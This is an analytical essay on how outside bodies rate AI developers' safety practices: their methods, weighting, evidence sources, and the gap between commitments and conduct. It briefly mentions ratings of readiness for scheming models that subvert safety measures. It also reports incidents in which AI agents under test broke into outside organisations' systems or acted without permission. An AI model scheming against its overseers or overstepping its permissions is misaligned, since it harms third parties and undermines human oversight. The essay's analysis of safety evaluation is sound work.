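# Methodological choices in rating AI developers' safety practice

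## Who rates AI developers' safety, and what must a rater decide?

A safety rating of an AI developer is a grade or percentage that an outside body gives a company for how well it finds and limits the risks of the models it builds. The four main ratings all began between October 2023 and November 2024. They are run by a nonprofit that convenes a panel of professors and policy specialists, a research organisation that scores company policies criterion by criterion, a group of university researchers who measure disclosure, and an individual who runs a website. Their results do not always agree, even on which of two companies is ahead, and the disagreements are hard to interpret without knowing what each rater set out to grade and how it calculated its scores.

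### The companies and the documents they publish

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some ratings also include Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, though not all of them are at the frontier at any given time. The term also implies potential danger. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety.

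A safety framework is a published company policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit those severe risks. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a framework should outline the company's risk management practices and justify why they keep risk at an acceptable level. Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its makers cannot stop. Stelling and colleagues recommend building a framework around if-then rules: if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company must have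 safeguards of a certain strength in place, and if it cannot supply them, it pauses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists other usual contents, including a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for changing the policy.

These documents became more common after the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where companies promised to write them. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, twelve companies had done so, and six others had made the promise but published nothing.

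A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer releases with a particular model to report the model's tests, limits and safeguards. In a framework, by contrast, a company makes commitments that can cover models it has not built yet.

### Why outsiders do the grading

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get a safety licence before training or releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, described "an unregulated industry" in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). That description is now somewhat less accurate. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework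 and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

These laws mostly require companies to write things down, and few require independent audits. Illinois's SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) singles out, is an exception. China comes closer to requiring advance approval, with algorithm filings and security assessments before deployment. Governments can also intervene case by case, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's newly released model Fable 5 under an export-control directive. That was an emergency measure, though, and it doesn't show how carefully other companies work.

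The companies' own promises have meanwhile become looser. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from FLI's latest results that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Because Axios was reporting FLI's findings, the two count as one piece of evidence.

Stelling and colleagues expect grades to have several effects. When one company commits to a measure, a published comparison makes it harder for the others to call the measure impractical. A company that cares what recruits and regulators think may improve to protect its reputation. Detailed scores show a company which gaps to close, and they help regulators, investors and businesses that build on the models make decisions. These are the hopes of people who publish ratings, and they are a reason to rate companies whether or not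 the effects appear.

### The raters

The best-known rating is FLI's AI Safety Index. Its web page, *AI Safety Index* (2026), dates the first edition, which covered six companies, to November 2024 and lists two more in July and December 2025. The fourth, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026, and all FLI figures here come from it unless another edition is named. In it, FLI graded nine companies on 37 indicators. An indicator is one item on which a rater collects or scores evidence, such as whether independent experts could test a model before its release. FLI groups its indicators into six domains, and each domain gets its own grade. A panel of seven outside experts gives the grades, using public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

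| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities on current flagship models; outside testing and review; rewards for people who report flaws | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks; protection of safeguards against tampering; watermarking; privacy; serious incidents; military use | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework handles risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance | B- |
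| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities | D+ |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | The company's legal structure and mandate; protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure of the instructions and intended behaviour given to models; voluntary commitments; incident reporting; stance on safety laws | B+ |

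The Future of Life Institute rates different kinds of things in different domains. It looks at the assessments a company has carried out for Risk Assessment, a published text for Safety Frameworks, and demonstrated outcomes for Current Harms, such as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Anthropic came first overall with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI governance and risk management, rates only the frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers, and SaferAI graded companies out of five. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* it reported that no company had come near the "strong" band above four. SaferAI has since narrowed the evidence and refined the scale. Stelling and colleagues, all at SaferAI at the time, scored twelve frameworks on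 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The team calculated that a company matching the highest score on every criterion would get 54%. They disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. FLI notes an update to the ratings in July 2026.

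Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, giving each company a percentage in categories such as protection against model theft, safety research, and readiness for scheming, meaning models that pretend to share their developers' aims while subverting safety measures. The best of the seven companies scored 8% on scheming. He weighted criteria and categories by their importance for safety and by how much the evidence could reveal, but he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorsed the words more than the numbers. He has not maintained the site since September 2025, so its scores are now a historical record, but its method is still a useful comparison.

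Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023. They give companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and use after release. A company can score well even if its model is poor or dangerous. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, gives the average score as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in the third edition, for 2025. In that edition, IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers added indicators and new companies between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

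Other raters include fifteen researchers who scored companies against 42 recommended policies in an early exercise published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They found that no company met more than 82% of the policies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a risk-management assessment that a UC Berkeley group made in April 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security start-up Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks on the models themselves. These benchmarks test products and provide little information about how a company makes its decisions.

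The raters also borrow from one another. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators and much of the evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, but its own panel did the scoring. Its Existential Safety domain built on AI Lab Watch's record of published research. When these ratings agree on those topics, they are therefore not fully independent.

### From evidence to a grade

Anthropic's C+ in the Summer 2026 index is a convenient score to follow from beginning to end.

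A rater must first choose the rated unit, the thing that receives the score. FLI rates companies, even though some of its evidence concerns only a company's flagship model. The rater then collects evidence. FLI's staff gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, added Anthropic's survey answers, and arranged everything in a set of grading sheets for each domain. The evidence window is the period whose documents and events count, so anything Anthropic did on 4 June falls outside it.

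A rater also needs a non-disclosure rule, which determines how to score a practice on which it has no information. Outsiders rarely learn, for instance, how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose its indicators to avoid such questions, but this does not remove every gap. SaferAI gives 0% for any criterion that a company's framework does not mention. FLI's reviewers had no fixed score to apply, and where evidence on a company was thin they interpreted the missing information in different ways.

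Each reviewer gave Anthropic a letter grade in the domains within their expertise, and FLI converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ through 3.0 for a B and 2.0 for a C to 0 for an F. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' numbers.

What remains is to make one number out of six. Nearly every rater does this with a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

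*S* is the composite score, and *n* is the number of parts that go into it, which may be domains or criteria. The score on part *i* is *s<sub>i</sub>*, and that part's weight is *w<sub>i</sub>*. If the weights add up to 1, the denominator is 1 and can be ignored.

FLI gives its six domains equal weight, so each *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1/6. Within a domain, the reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit. With the letters in the table above, the sum is 2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3 = 15.3, and a sixth of that is 2.55. FLI's published figure is 2.66. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the formula uses the panel's average, which usually falls between two letters, while the table shows only the letter.

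The last step is to convert the score into a headline grade. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although it is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). FLI seems to round down, and the other companies' overall grades in its table fit that rule. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table but a C+ in one passage of the same report, which is the grade that rounding to the nearest letter would give.

The same formula yields SaferAI's figure for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues used it first to combine the criteria within each of four dimensions, and then to combine the dimensions, weighted at a quarter each. Anthropic scored 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. These scores average 34.25%, which Stelling and colleagues report as 34%. SaferAI does not convert its percentages into letter grades.

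### The decisions along the chain

A different rater could have chosen differently at every one of these steps. The main decisions are these:

- The rater chooses the rated unit, which may be a company, a division, a model or a document.
- It sets the evidence window and settles how often to rate again.
- It can give credit for stated policy, what a company says in public documents that it does or will do, or for observed conduct, what tests, incidents, reporting or inspection can show it to have done.
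- It either keeps to public information or asks the companies for more.
- It needs a non-disclosure rule for practices that nobody outside has seen.
- Scores may come from experts who use their own judgment, or from a rubric, a written set of criteria with a description of what earns each score.
- Somebody has to set the weights, and with them how far a good mark in one domain can make up for a bad one in another.
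- The rater can hold every company to an absolute standard, a fixed description of adequate practice, or use relative grading, in which a company's mark depends on how the others perform.
- It must settle whether one rubric will do for all, including small companies, Chinese companies under different laws, and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
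- Finally it picks the form of the result, a letter, a percentage or a rank, and where one grade ends and the next begins.

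## Should a company be graded on what it promises or on what it does?

A company's stated policy is harder to separate from its observed conduct than the two terms suggest, because much of what outsiders know about its conduct comes from documents the company wrote itself. Raters in fact grade four different things:

- Commitments are what a company says it will do, in a safety framework, an internal policy or a pledge to a government.
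- Documented implementation is a record that the company did something, such as a system card that reports a test.
- Outcomes are what happened when people used or attacked the models, including benchmark results, break-ins and deaths that lead to lawsuits.
- Political conduct is how the company deals with lawmakers and governments, for example which safety laws it supports.

A company might promise in its framework to have outside experts test a model before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 documents some such tests, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and by government institutes in the US and the UK. Whether the tests did any good would show up in outcomes, for instance if users later got help with a weapon from the model. In 2024, OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a California bill with requirements for third-party evaluations, arguing that such rules would hinder innovation. The grading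 sheets that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers include all of these facts about OpenAI, and a reviewer could reasonably give the company a different mark for each.

### Where FLI grades promises and where it grades conduct

The Future of Life Institute's six domains cover all four kinds of evidence, but the mix varies widely from one domain to another. The table below sorts the indicators according to the institute's descriptions of them, and some could go in either column.

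| Domain | Mostly grades | Also contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Documented implementation | Nothing else |
| Current Harms | Outcomes: benchmark results and serious incidents | Implementation (watermarking, privacy, protection of safeguards); dealings with the military |
| Safety Frameworks | Commitments | Nothing else |
| Existential Safety | Implementation: research, monitoring of models inside the company | Commitments (the published strategy) |
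| Governance & Accountability | Commitments: legal structure, whistleblowing policy | Conduct towards staff who raise concerns |
| Information Sharing | Implementation: what the company publishes and reports | Commitments (signatures on codes and pledges); political conduct |

The choice of domain can reverse the order of two companies. For Safety Frameworks, the panel gave Meta a C- and Alibaba Cloud, which has no published framework, a D-. For Current Harms, it gave Meta the D- and Alibaba Cloud the C-. On FLI's grade-point scale, a C- is 1.7 and a D- is 0.7, so Meta is a point ahead on its promises and a point behind on what its products did, and averaging the two domains gives each company 1.2. The reviewers praised Meta's framework for its threat modelling (working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster), but held a $375 million jury finding over children's safety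 against its products. They found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected.

Political conduct has little effect on the overall grade. A company's stance on safety regulation is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing, which supplies a sixth of the grade, so a reviewer who weighted the ten equally would give it a sixtieth of the total. Some reviewers clearly cared about it anyway. A headline finding of the 2026 report is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sound more reassuring about safety than their companies' commercial behaviour and legislative positions justify. FLI therefore considers stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice. If that is right, a domain that consists only of commitments should perhaps count for less than one that consists mostly of outcomes.

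### SaferAI's case for scoring the text alone

SaferAI made the opposite choice when it narrowed its ratings to the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for doing so. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep managing risk, whereas a system card or research paper may only record something the company did once. For example, a 2022 Anthropic paper described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attacked a model without a fixed list of harms to look for. If the current framework doesn't mention a practice like that, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it. Second, they argue that scoring frameworks alone is fairer, because large companies publish more and a rater who read everything might reward volume. Third, ratings that use system cards may be inconsistent, because the cards vary in depth even between models from the same company.

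The point about formal commitment has some legal support, since the fines in California's SB 53 apply to a company's framework and not to its research papers. But a framework binds a company only as far as its wording does. Stelling and colleagues therefore score "we may consider" lower than "we will", and they found that most companies use the weaker wording for important steps such as pausing development. The fairness argument has some merit, but grading formal commitments replaces one bias with another, because it favors companies that write detailed policy documents over careful companies that write little down.

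Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published in August 2025, dropped those limits. xAI later published a model card for Grok 4.1. Because SaferAI scores the text at face value, the missing Grok 4 card could not lower xAI's score of 16%.

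Stelling and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that they chose practices companies ought to document in public. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but they regard that exposure as part of a framework's purpose. On this view, a low score means the published text describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does internally. That is a fair answer to the concern about underrating a careful company that publishes little, since it could raise its score by writing down what it already does. But the method can still overrate a company that promises a lot and does little. This mistake is more dangerous because readers who rely on the score will trust a company that hasn't earned it. Publishing scores may even make the mistake more common, since, as Stelling and colleagues note, public assessment could encourage companies to make strong commitments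 mainly for the sake of their reputation.

A company can also keep a poor promise. It might set its danger thresholds so high that no model crosses them in time, or hire auditors who know too little or depend on it too much. SaferAI's criteria can show whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process works. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind to this narrow scope, since broader ratings put Google DeepMind ahead.

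### Whistleblowing: a policy beside a track record

The cleanest comparison of policy with conduct is in the Governance & Accountability domain, where the Future of Life Institute uses separate indicators to rate the same companies on the quality of their whistleblowing policies and on their treatment of people who spoke up.

FLI rates the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10 in five groups: reporting channels, protection against retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It then averages the five group scores. Most of the items come from an international standard on whistleblowing, guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce and an EU directive. FLI gives no number for a company's track record. It lists known cases, agreements that forbid former staff to criticise the company, and resignations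 over safety, and leaves the judgment to the reviewers.

| Company | Policy quality (0–10) | Exceptions to non-disparagement agreements (0–10) | Evidence on conduct | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | No known retaliation case since mid-2025; gave up non-disparagement clauses in 2024 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 9 | An engineer claims unfair dismissal after protesting against military work; Google disputes it | C- |
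| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | Fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature; it cited sexual discrimination | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | Enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director | D+ |

On paper Meta is not far behind the leaders. It got full marks for confidentiality, for its list of forbidden forms of retaliation and for protecting staff who report violations of its safety framework, and it was the only company to score at all on staff training. The evidence about its conduct is much worse. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir, *Careless People*, Meta went to arbitration, claiming she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. It obtained an emergency ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. She could owe $50,000 for each breach. The panel concluded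 that Meta's enforcement of the agreement, and other cases in which it suppressed dissent, "undermined" its reasonable policy scores.

The policy score did include a warning sign, because Meta got 0 on the item for saying explicitly that such agreements can't stop someone from reporting a safety problem. But the item is one of seven in its group, and the group is one of five. If Meta had scored 10 on it, the group average would have risen by 10/7, or about 1.4, and the overall score by a fifth of that, from 4.7 to 5.0. So the clause most relevant to the Wynn-Williams case is worth less than a third of a point. A detailed checklist can describe a policy precisely and still give little weight to the provision that turns out to matter.

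The conduct evidence has weaknesses too. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, so her case is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat a researcher who reported a dangerous model. Several other entries are allegations that the companies deny. In one, a former Google UK employee alleged that the company punished her for reporting a manager, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims. There was no record of any kind for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation.

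### Did the companies keep their word to the White House?

Another way to connect promises with conduct is to check a list of promises one by one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies starting in July 2023. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on society's greatest challenges.

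The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if it had published enough evidence that it did what the indicator required, and a 0 otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 363 scores (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest. The scores reflect evidence up to 31 December 2024.

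The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had had only five months to act. According to the paper, the weakest area was the protection of model weights, where most companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for that area as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because the text lists Palantir at zero while the results table lists it at 100%. With sixteen companies, that difference changes the average by six points.

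A company could score low on security without having neglected it, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published and left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They acknowledge that a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private, and that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish proof. They limited themselves to company publications because this leaves each company in control of its own score. As a result, they measured documented implementation, which is between a promise and observed conduct.

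The high scores also need careful interpretation. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but many earned their points without doing anything because they don't make models that produce images or sound. The eight that do averaged 84%, still the best result of any commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also lists watermarking as the highest-scoring area and weight security as the lowest, but doesn't mention that many companies had no image or audio models to watermark.

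How a rating treats contradictory behaviour matters even more. Wang and colleagues looked for some evidence of effort, so they gave a company the point if it had taken steps in line with a commitment, even if it had also acted against it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, though the researchers observed that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. FLI's reviewers, who were judging outcomes, held the jury finding over children's safety against Meta.

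Grading was difficult partly because the commitments were vague. Nobody can say exactly what would fulfil a promise to "protect children", so the researchers had to set their own minimum standard. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion, and that companies report what they did. Companies that publish claims of success can still be wrong. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but got no point because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

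### Lobbying as evidence

Companies spend money on lobbying to get a result, so it can reveal what they want more reliably than policies, system cards or a chief executive's essay. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on the Illinois audit law, SB 315, shows that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, while a trade association whose members include Google and Meta opposed it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, meanwhile helped to found Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against "burdensome regulation".

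It is hard to turn this into a grade. A company doesn't necessarily agree with everything its trade association says, and OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company doesn't directly fund groups like the one associated with Brockman. Even basic facts can be unclear. One part of the 2026 report says OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, while the grading sheet says it took no public stance. The grading sheet also quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged the governor to follow federal rules rather than add state requirements. A reviewer could reasonably count that letter as opposition, but that would be an interpretation.

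Opposing a law may not be unsafe, because a company might sincerely believe that the law would do harm. Axios pointed out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of FLI's indicators records whether a company endorsed FLI's own call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Someone who thinks the prohibition is a mistake has no reason to treat a refusal to sign as evidence of carelessness. Testing, disclosure and the treatment of staff are easier to defend as measures of safety, because people who disagree about regulation can still agree on them.

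### The trouble with counting incidents

Outcomes seem to be the most convincing evidence, since the purpose of safety commitments and practices is to prevent harm. Outcomes already affect grades. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that scores for Current Harms in FLI's Winter 2025 index had fallen considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. The next edition of the index added a separate indicator for major incidents and how the company responded to them.

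Serious incidents are rare, however, so they are weak evidence of how safe a company is. Suppose one company averages one serious incident a year and another averages two. FLI publishes an edition about every six months, so the expected numbers for a single edition are 0.5 and 1. If incidents occur independently, the safer company has about a 53% chance of having at least as many as the other in that period, and roughly a one-in-six chance of having more. A rater who relied on the count would often rank the two companies wrongly or be unable to rank them.

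The amount of testing and the willingness to disclose distort the count further. The number of incidents that become public is roughly

$$N = r \times a \times d$$

where *a* is the amount of risky activity, such as the number of hazardous tests, *r* is the share of it that goes wrong, and *d* is the share of incidents that anyone outside hears about. Imagine a company that runs ten hazardous tests a year, has an accident in one of them and reports it. Its record shows one incident. Another company runs two tests, each with a 30% chance of an accident, and half of its accidents become known. On average its record shows 0.3 incidents a year (2 × 0.3 × 0.5), though it is three times as careless per test. Someone interested in total harm would want *r* × *a* and would count the first company's extra activity against it, which is reasonable. Nobody should want *d* in the score, because it rewards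 secrecy.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. At OpenAI and Anthropic, some agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The disclosures came after FLI's evidence window closed, so they don't affect the grades in its Summer 2026 index, where these four companies have the highest overall grades. A rater that simply counted disclosures would mark down all four but not DeepSeek or Mistral, which both have an F and whose documentation for their flagship models mentions no tests for hacking or for help with biological weapons.

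Such incidents reflect safety failures as well as honest reporting, though. A company that lets an agent escape from a test into someone else's network has failed at containment, one of the things a safety framework is supposed to ensure. Not all of the information depended on the developers' candour, either. In OpenAI's most serious case, the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A company that never runs such tests avoids this kind of accident, but it may release a model without knowing what the model can do.

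### Grading the response, or the kept promise

A rating can count incidents without punishing openness by grading what a company does afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's new indicator partly does this. The reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for properly addressing an incident in which an agent acted without permission. The Winter 2025 reviewers' advice to OpenAI, as Cumming quotes it, included acting "less adversarially toward alleged victims". A rater could look at how quickly the company told the people affected, whether it stopped the activity that caused the problem, and whether it published enough for others to avoid the same mistake. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training or testing, and a rater can record the length and scope of such pauses.

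The weakness of this approach is that a company largely controls how its own response is described. A firm with good lawyers and an experienced communications team may look more responsible than one that quietly fixed the problem. The severity of the incident also has to count, since an excellent response doesn't undo a death. A rater could also make the penalty depend on who revealed the incident, deducting little if the company reported it first and much more if the news came from a victim, a journalist or a court. That would at least give companies a reason to disclose incidents. FLI leaves such choices to individual reviewers.

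Scoring kept promises, as Wang and colleagues did, can reward a company for promising less. Suppose one company makes ten promises and keeps six, while another makes two and keeps both. The first scores 60% and the second 100%, though the first may be doing much more. A company can also raise its score by weakening a promise before it comes due, as FLI's panel says the four leaders have done with their pledges to pause. The White House study avoided the problem of unequal lists because all 16 companies had signed the same commitments. But each company writes its own framework, so a rater would have to combine the share of promises kept with some measure of how demanding they were. SaferAI's scores could supply that measure.

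Outsiders can easily check some promises, such as whether a company released a system card with a model, published the results of tests it had promised to run, or released a policy by the date it gave. xAI broke a promise of this kind when it released Grok 4 without a system card, and outsiders could establish this without access to the company or judgments about its culture. Promises about internal security or about who can stop a release are hard to check from outside. They may be the most important ones in a framework, but a rater restricted to public information can usually grade only their wording.

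## Is public information enough, or should companies supply evidence?

When outsiders can't check a company's promise, a rater can use public documents alone, question the company, or rely on a third party that the company has given access under a confidentiality agreement. SaferAI scores only published frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses both public evidence and a questionnaire. None of the four main raters has confidential access, although FLI credits companies that give outside testers access.

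| Source of evidence | What someone can check | Who can check it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the rater read the documents correctly, but rarely whether they are true | Anyone | Favours companies that publish a lot, and misses what they leave out |
| Voluntary answers that the rater publishes | Whether the score follows from the answer | Anyone can check the scoring, but only insiders know if the answer is true | Companies with good answers have more reason to reply, and they choose the wording |
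| Confidential access | Whether practice matches the claim, as far as the access goes | The auditor, and sometimes a regulator | The company often picks and pays the auditor, and may have a say in what comes out |

### What public documents can settle

The main advantage of public evidence is that readers can redo the rating themselves. SaferAI prints a quotation beside every score, so anyone who thinks a company deserved a higher one can check the passage and dispute the score. The public record also sometimes includes practices that a company kept quiet but journalists reported.

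Public documents are much weaker evidence about the quality of a company's tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that published results rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. None of the 13 companies that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A reader of the system card therefore can't tell whether a model did well on a test because it had already seen the answers.

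### How the Transparency Index changed its evidence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has used both its own searches and company reports, which gives some idea of how much the source of evidence matters. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information on 10 companies, scored them against 100 indicators and sent them the scores so they could object. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on their own practices. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85.

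Much of that rise came from information that companies had not made public before. According to Wan and colleagues, the average company disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. If each earned a point, new disclosures supplied about 29% of the average score of 58. Without them the average would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. New information accounted for roughly half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Some of it was easy to supply, such as the clarification that a company used no human labour to create training data. Other disclosures were more substantial, such as the computing power that several companies had used to train their main models.

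Asking companies for evidence can add information to the public record, which searching alone can't do. The gain doesn't always last. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

The third edition, in December 2025, mixed the two methods. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven sent reports, and the team gathered the information itself for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using AI agents to help search and reviewing by hand everything the agents found. The average score fell to 40.69. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, had all sent reports and averaged 78, while the three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, had sent none and averaged 15.

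This pattern has two plausible explanations. A company that cares about transparency is more likely to write a report, and a company that writes one can point to information that an outsider would miss. Both probably contribute, and Wan and colleagues accept that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process. But the source of the evidence doesn't explain every change in score. Anthropic sent a report in 2024 and none in 2025, and it lost only 5 points, whereas Meta sent one both times and lost 29. The averages of 37, 58 and 41 don't form a clean trend, because the team changed the evidence for the second figure and both the evidence and the indicators for the 2025 figure.

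### The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) emailed its latest company survey on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. FLI describes the survey as having 35 questions, but the copy in its appendix has 34. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most questions are multiple choice, and companies could skip any of them.

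The record of survey replies starts with the Summer 2025 edition, covered in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Later reports give their own counts.

| Edition | Companies rated | Companies that answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 7 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 43% |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 63% |
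| Summer 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | 56% |

The response rate fell in 2026 only because FLI added Mistral, which didn't reply. Five of the other eight companies replied, the same number as in the previous edition. Meta replied for the first time in these three editions, while xAI stopped replying. DeepSeek didn't reply in any of the three.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes companies' survey answers in full, and it told them in advance not to include anything confidential. Readers can therefore see what the reviewers saw, but the survey can't collect the secrets that make outside judgment hard. FLI also can't verify the answers. It says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and it calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

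Some answers are believable anyway, because a company has no reason to invent them. OpenAI told FLI that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and Z.ai said that it had not commissioned independent testing of its model before release. Without the survey, a reviewer would have found no information on these points and would have had to guess what that meant. Flattering answers deserve more caution. Anthropic said it had fully implemented most of the policies in its safety framework, and FLI records the same for Meta but lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be further behind, or they may have a stricter idea of what counts as finished.

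### Where an answer earned credit

The survey's effect is clearest in the scores for whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind doesn't publish its policy, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names the company survey as its source for Google's score. In the Winter 2025 index, FLI listed Google DeepMind's survey response, including its whistleblowing details, among the company's improvements. Meta didn't answer that survey and scored 2.2 out of 10. In Summer 2026 it answered and scored 4.7, and its score on the items specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8.

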